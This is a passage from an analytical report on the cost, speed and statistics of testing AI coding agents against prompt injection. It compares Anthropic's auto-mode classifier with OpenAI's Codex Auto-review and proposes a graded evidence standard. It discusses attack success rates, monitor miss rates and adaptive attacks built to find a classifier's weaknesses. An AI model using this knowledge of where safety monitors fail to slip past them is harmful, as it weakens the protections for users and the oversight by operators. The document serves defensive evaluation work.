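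Human attackers cost more. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena paid $40,000 in prizes for three weeks of work by 464 people, or less than $5 per successful attack. A month-long contest in 2025 offered $171,800 in prizes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Neither figure includes the organisers' salaries or the cost of running the models.

New scenarios are probably the largest expense. Zhou and colleagues note that recent expert-written network-management benchmarks contained fewer than 300 questions even after months of effort. The table uses an assumed cost of $500 per scenario, based on a skilled tester who costs $1,000 a day and needs half a day to write and check each one. Each run costs between $0.24 and $1.60.

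| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check one change | Repeat the August design | Tell a 5% attack success rate from 2%, then attack adaptively |
| Configurations | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Scenarios | 100 existing | 72 new | 322 new, 40 of them also attacked adaptively |
| Runs | 600 | 5,760 | up to 14,440 |
| Running cost | $140 to $960 | $1,400 to $9,200 | $3,500 to $23,000 |
| Writing scenarios | none | $36,000 | $161,000 |
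| Prizes for human attackers | none | none | $40,000 |
| Total | under $1,000 | $37,000 to $45,000 | $204,000 to $224,000 |
| Machine time | 3 hours | 25 hours | under 3 days |

If these assumptions are roughly right, running the agents accounts for at most a fifth of the medium test's cost and about a tenth of the large one's. Most of the delay also comes from people. The Arena took three weeks, and Apollo's work on auto mode took two. In the August comparison, 21 days passed between the version cutoff and publication, although the runs could have finished in about one day.

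### The case for moving fast

These products can change a lot in three weeks. By the time Anthropic published its results for Codex v0.144.5, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review. According to the blog post *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a stable version of Codex came out on 5 August and another on 7 August, the day the comparison appeared. The second added an option for sending approval requests to Auto-review. Anyone who read the comparison and installed Codex that day got a version the comparison did not cover. A more careful test would have taken longer, so the version it covered would have been even more out of date when the results were published.

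Waiting for a rigorous comparison can also leave users exposed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI built Auto-review partly because frequent approval requests drove people to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. With Auto-review, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. People also skip approvals in Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, according to Anthropic.

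Based on the August figures, about 190 of every 1,000 attacks like those in the test would succeed against people using Full Access, compared with about 58 under Auto-review. If OpenAI had delayed Auto-review for three more weeks of testing, people who would have switched to it would have faced the higher rate during that time.

Statistical significance is also the wrong requirement for some decisions. Suppose a team must choose between two classifiers that cost the same, block the same amount of legitimate work and are equally easy to replace. If attacks breached the first in 6 scenarios and the second in 2, the second is the better choice, even though the difference could easily be chance. Requiring a p-value below 5% would only make the team ignore this result or delay the decision.

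### What a wrong answer costs

The argument for speed is strongest when a team is adding a protection that it can easily remove, and much weaker when the team is removing one. The browser test in Anthropic's system card and the experiment with paid testers both suggest that the classifier provides real protection. But a team that relied only on the August comparison, in which auto mode prevented at most two successful prompt injections, might drop the classifier to save computing costs.

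A quick test can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. In tests before its release, OpenAI's Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, and 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included other categories such as destructive deletions. In the August comparison, the attack success rate was about 70% lower under Auto-review than under Full Access. Denial rates and the drop in attack success measure different things, because Auto-review checks only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. Still, a team that relied on the 99.3% figure alone would have expected much more protection than the August comparison suggests. Trębacz and colleagues warned against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

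Mistakes about permissions affect more people and last longer. Anthropic published the August comparison as part of its case for making auto mode the default, and a default applies to every user who doesn't change it. If a test wrongly indicates that a product is safe enough for wider permissions, users may keep running it with those permissions long after people have forgotten the test.

The need for a fast answer is also a weak reason to publish an outdated comparison with a rival. Testing the new version of Auto-review on the same 72 scenarios would have taken 720 runs, or about $400 and a little over three hours at the prices and speeds above. Maximum reasoning effort would have raised both figures, and Anthropic would have needed Trajectory Labs to set up the new version. Even so, by waiting a few days, Anthropic could have replaced the footnote about the new version with a result.

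### Faster tests for every change

The useful test that takes the fewest resources is a fixed set of scenarios that a team runs on the old and new configurations after every change, pairing the results by scenario. The scenarios already exist, so the team only has to run them and have someone read the results.

Teams should run both configurations at the same time rather than compare the new one with stored results. When Karamchandani and colleagues renamed tools in AgentDojo, agents completed 5.2 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks that did not use those tools. The researchers suggest that the provider's model may have changed during the experiment. In another of their benchmarks, two batches of runs with identical inputs gave attack success rates about 2 points apart, even with 203 cases and three runs of each. A team that treats every 2-point change as real will spend much of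 its time investigating random variation.

Under a standard model from educational testing, a run gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of passing the task. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, so it is about 13 times lower at 2%. Ndzomga therefore kept only tasks that earlier agents had passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. When he ranked agents built with software that was not in the data used to select tasks, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs in the right order. They were much worse at predicting the agents' actual scores.

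This method has limits in security testing because few attacks on a well-defended agent succeed 30% to 70% of the time. Ndzomga left one benchmark out of his main results because only four of its tasks fell in that range. A shortened suite would also miss a change that made the agent vulnerable to attacks that had always failed before. Running the informative scenarios first and the rest before release makes more sense. If the new version does badly on the first group, the team can stop and fix it before running the others.

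Ending each run early also saves money. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will complete a task, and largely preserved the rankings on three benchmarks of legitimate tasks. In a security test, an agent could behave well for 40 steps and then leak files in the last one, so testers would need to check the predictions on attacks before relying on them.

### Stopping a test early

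A team in a hurry will want to look at the results before a test ends and stop if the answer seems clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test produces too many false alarms. If two configurations are equally secure and the team checks after each fifth of the data, stopping whenever the p-value falls below 5%, it will find a false difference about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each check includes all the earlier data.

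Group-sequential limits, which statisticians developed for medical trials, correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. Pocock's version uses the same limit every time, a p-value of about 0.016 for five checks. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts with a very strict limit and loosens it to close to 5% by the last check. Both keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%.

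In the registration example, the maker of an invented email agent planned to test versions 4.2 and 4.3 on 320 scenarios, running each scenario five times on each version. If the registered plan had also put the scenarios in random order and included five checks, one after every 64 scenarios, the test could have gone as follows.

| Check | Scenarios so far | Breached only on 4.2 | Breached only on 4.3 | p-value | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
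|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 9 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 128 | 19 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 192 | | | | 0.008 |
| 4 | 256 | | | | 0.023 |
| 5 | 320 | | | | 0.041 |

A tester using the ordinary 5% threshold would have stopped at the first check. Under the O'Brien–Fleming limits, the test continues to the second check and then stops in favour of version 4.3.

Stopping there saves 1,920 of the 3,200 runs, or about eight hours and, at $1.29 a run, $2,500. That is a modest saving if the scenarios already exist. If people are writing them in batches during the test, stopping early also saves writing 192 scenarios, which would take 96 working days under the earlier assumption. Early stopping is therefore most valuable when each new test item takes skilled labour.

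Stopping a test early tends to exaggerate the difference between versions, because testers stop when the results look unusually good. The estimate so far is that version 4.3 lowers the share of breached scenarios by 12.5 percentage points, which may be too large. Even after stopping early, the tester still has to finish the 200 ordinary tasks that measure benign utility.

Always-valid tests let the team check as often as it likes. One kind works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets on the new version each time the two versions disagree. If the attack succeeds only on the old version, the tester multiplies the money by 1.6. If it succeeds only on the new version, the tester multiplies it by 0.4. When the versions are equally secure, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is

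0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1

so the tester cannot expect to make money. The probability of ever reaching $40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the tester looks. That matches the risk, in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, of wrongly declaring the new version better.

After the first 64 scenarios in the example, the tester would have 1.6⁹ × 0.4, or about $27. If the next disagreement also favoured version 4.3, the total would rise to $44 and the test could stop, well before the second scheduled check. The tester has to choose the multipliers in advance, and a bad choice can make the test miss a real difference. If version 4.3 won only 60% of disagreements, the tester's money would usually dwindle with these multipliers and would reach $40 only about one time in five.

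### A graded standard

How much evidence a team needs depends on what it will do with the result. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* makes a similar point about reliability, noting that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone, and that aircraft systems have to meet stricter targets when failure would be worse. The standard proposed below applies this idea to security comparisons, based on the evidence on costs, errors and release schedules. Nobody has tried it, and the specific numbers are judgements that others could reasonably change.

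| Use of the result | Minimum evidence | Expires after | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal decision | Old and new configurations run together on at least 100 frozen scenarios, plus ordinary tasks; a non-inferiority test before removing a safeguard | 30 days | "Attacks breached B in fewer of our test scenarios than A" (internal only) |
| Release note | A significant paired result on attacks the developers had not seen, with a confidence interval and benign utility | 90 days | "In our tests in May, attacks breached B in x of n scenarios and A in y" |
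| Public claim against a competitor | A registered test by an outside tester who is free to publish; fixed and adaptive attacks with equal budgets; both products' current versions | 90 days | "In May, B version 2 resisted these attacks better than C version 5" |
| Basis for wider permissions | Adaptive attacks by programs and people on the exact configuration, with the new permissions; an upper bound on breaches below a limit set in advance; a gradual, reversible rollout | 90 days, or as soon as someone finds a working attack | "Attacks breached x of n scenarios, and the true share could be as high as u. This is not a guarantee" |

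A result in any row also expires when a product it covers changes its model, safeguards, tools or default permissions. The 90-day limit is based on how often attackers' methods get a fresh test. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the Arena every quarter because security benchmarks go out of date quickly. The contest has since become more frequent. It ran in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

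When a result expires, the vendor can leave the report online with its date but should stop using it in advertising or as grounds for a new decision. In October, Anthropic announced on the page containing the August comparison that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. By then, the tested versions were 97 days old, and Anthropic says there that the data are specific to Claude Code. Under the proposed standard, Anthropic would have needed newer evidence for the wider rollout. It may have had such evidence but did not add it to the page.

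Vendors with weekly releases could hardly make any claims if each update ended them. A vendor could therefore renew a claim about its own product by running the frozen suite on the new version and showing that it is no less secure. It should compare each new version with the one that went through the full test, not with the previous release. Otherwise, with a 2-point margin, five updates in a row could each pass and together leave the product 10 percentage points worse. Renewal should not extend the 90 days, because a frozen suite contains no new kinds of attack.

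Wider permissions need a further exception, because switching them off on the ninetieth day could disrupt many users' work. A vendor could keep them on for another two weeks while it finishes a new test, unless someone has found a working attack.

### One hardening change under the standard

Apollo's retest of auto mode is a useful case for trying out these rules. In the retest, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic did not publish the number of held-out attacks, so the table applies these reported changes to two possible numbers. Both columns assume that the attacks are independent and that the classifier originally missed 12% of them.

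| | 100 attacks | 400 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before hardening | 12 | 48 |
| Newly caught | 6 | 24 |
| Newly missed | 2 | 7 |
| Missed after hardening | 8 | 31 |
| p-value | 0.29 | 0.003 |

The result from 100 attacks is enough for an internal decision because Anthropic could easily reverse the hardening. The evidence favours the new version, and waiting for statistical significance would leave users with the old one, which probably misses more attacks. Someone should still read the newly missed attacks before release. If those attacks would have leaked passwords, while the newly caught ones would only have deleted temporary files, the hardened classifier could be more dangerous than the old one. The team would also need to check that the hardened classifier doesn't block more legitimate work.

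A release note would need something like the 400 attacks, which give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9 percentage points for the reduction in the miss rate. If the classifier still allowed legitimate work, Anthropic could write that it missed 31 of 400 unseen attacks, down from 48. The result would not support a claim that auto mode now stops 92% of attacks, because Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and real traffic is different.

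Neither number of attacks would support a claim of better security than Codex, because the test did not include Codex. Neither number would justify wider permissions either. With 31 misses in 400 attacks, the true miss rate on similar attacks could be as high as about 11%. The attacks also tested only the classifier, not how often an attacker could first get the model to attempt something harmful. To justify wider permissions, Anthropic would have to set a limit on breaches of the whole agent and then let attackers adapt to the hardened version.
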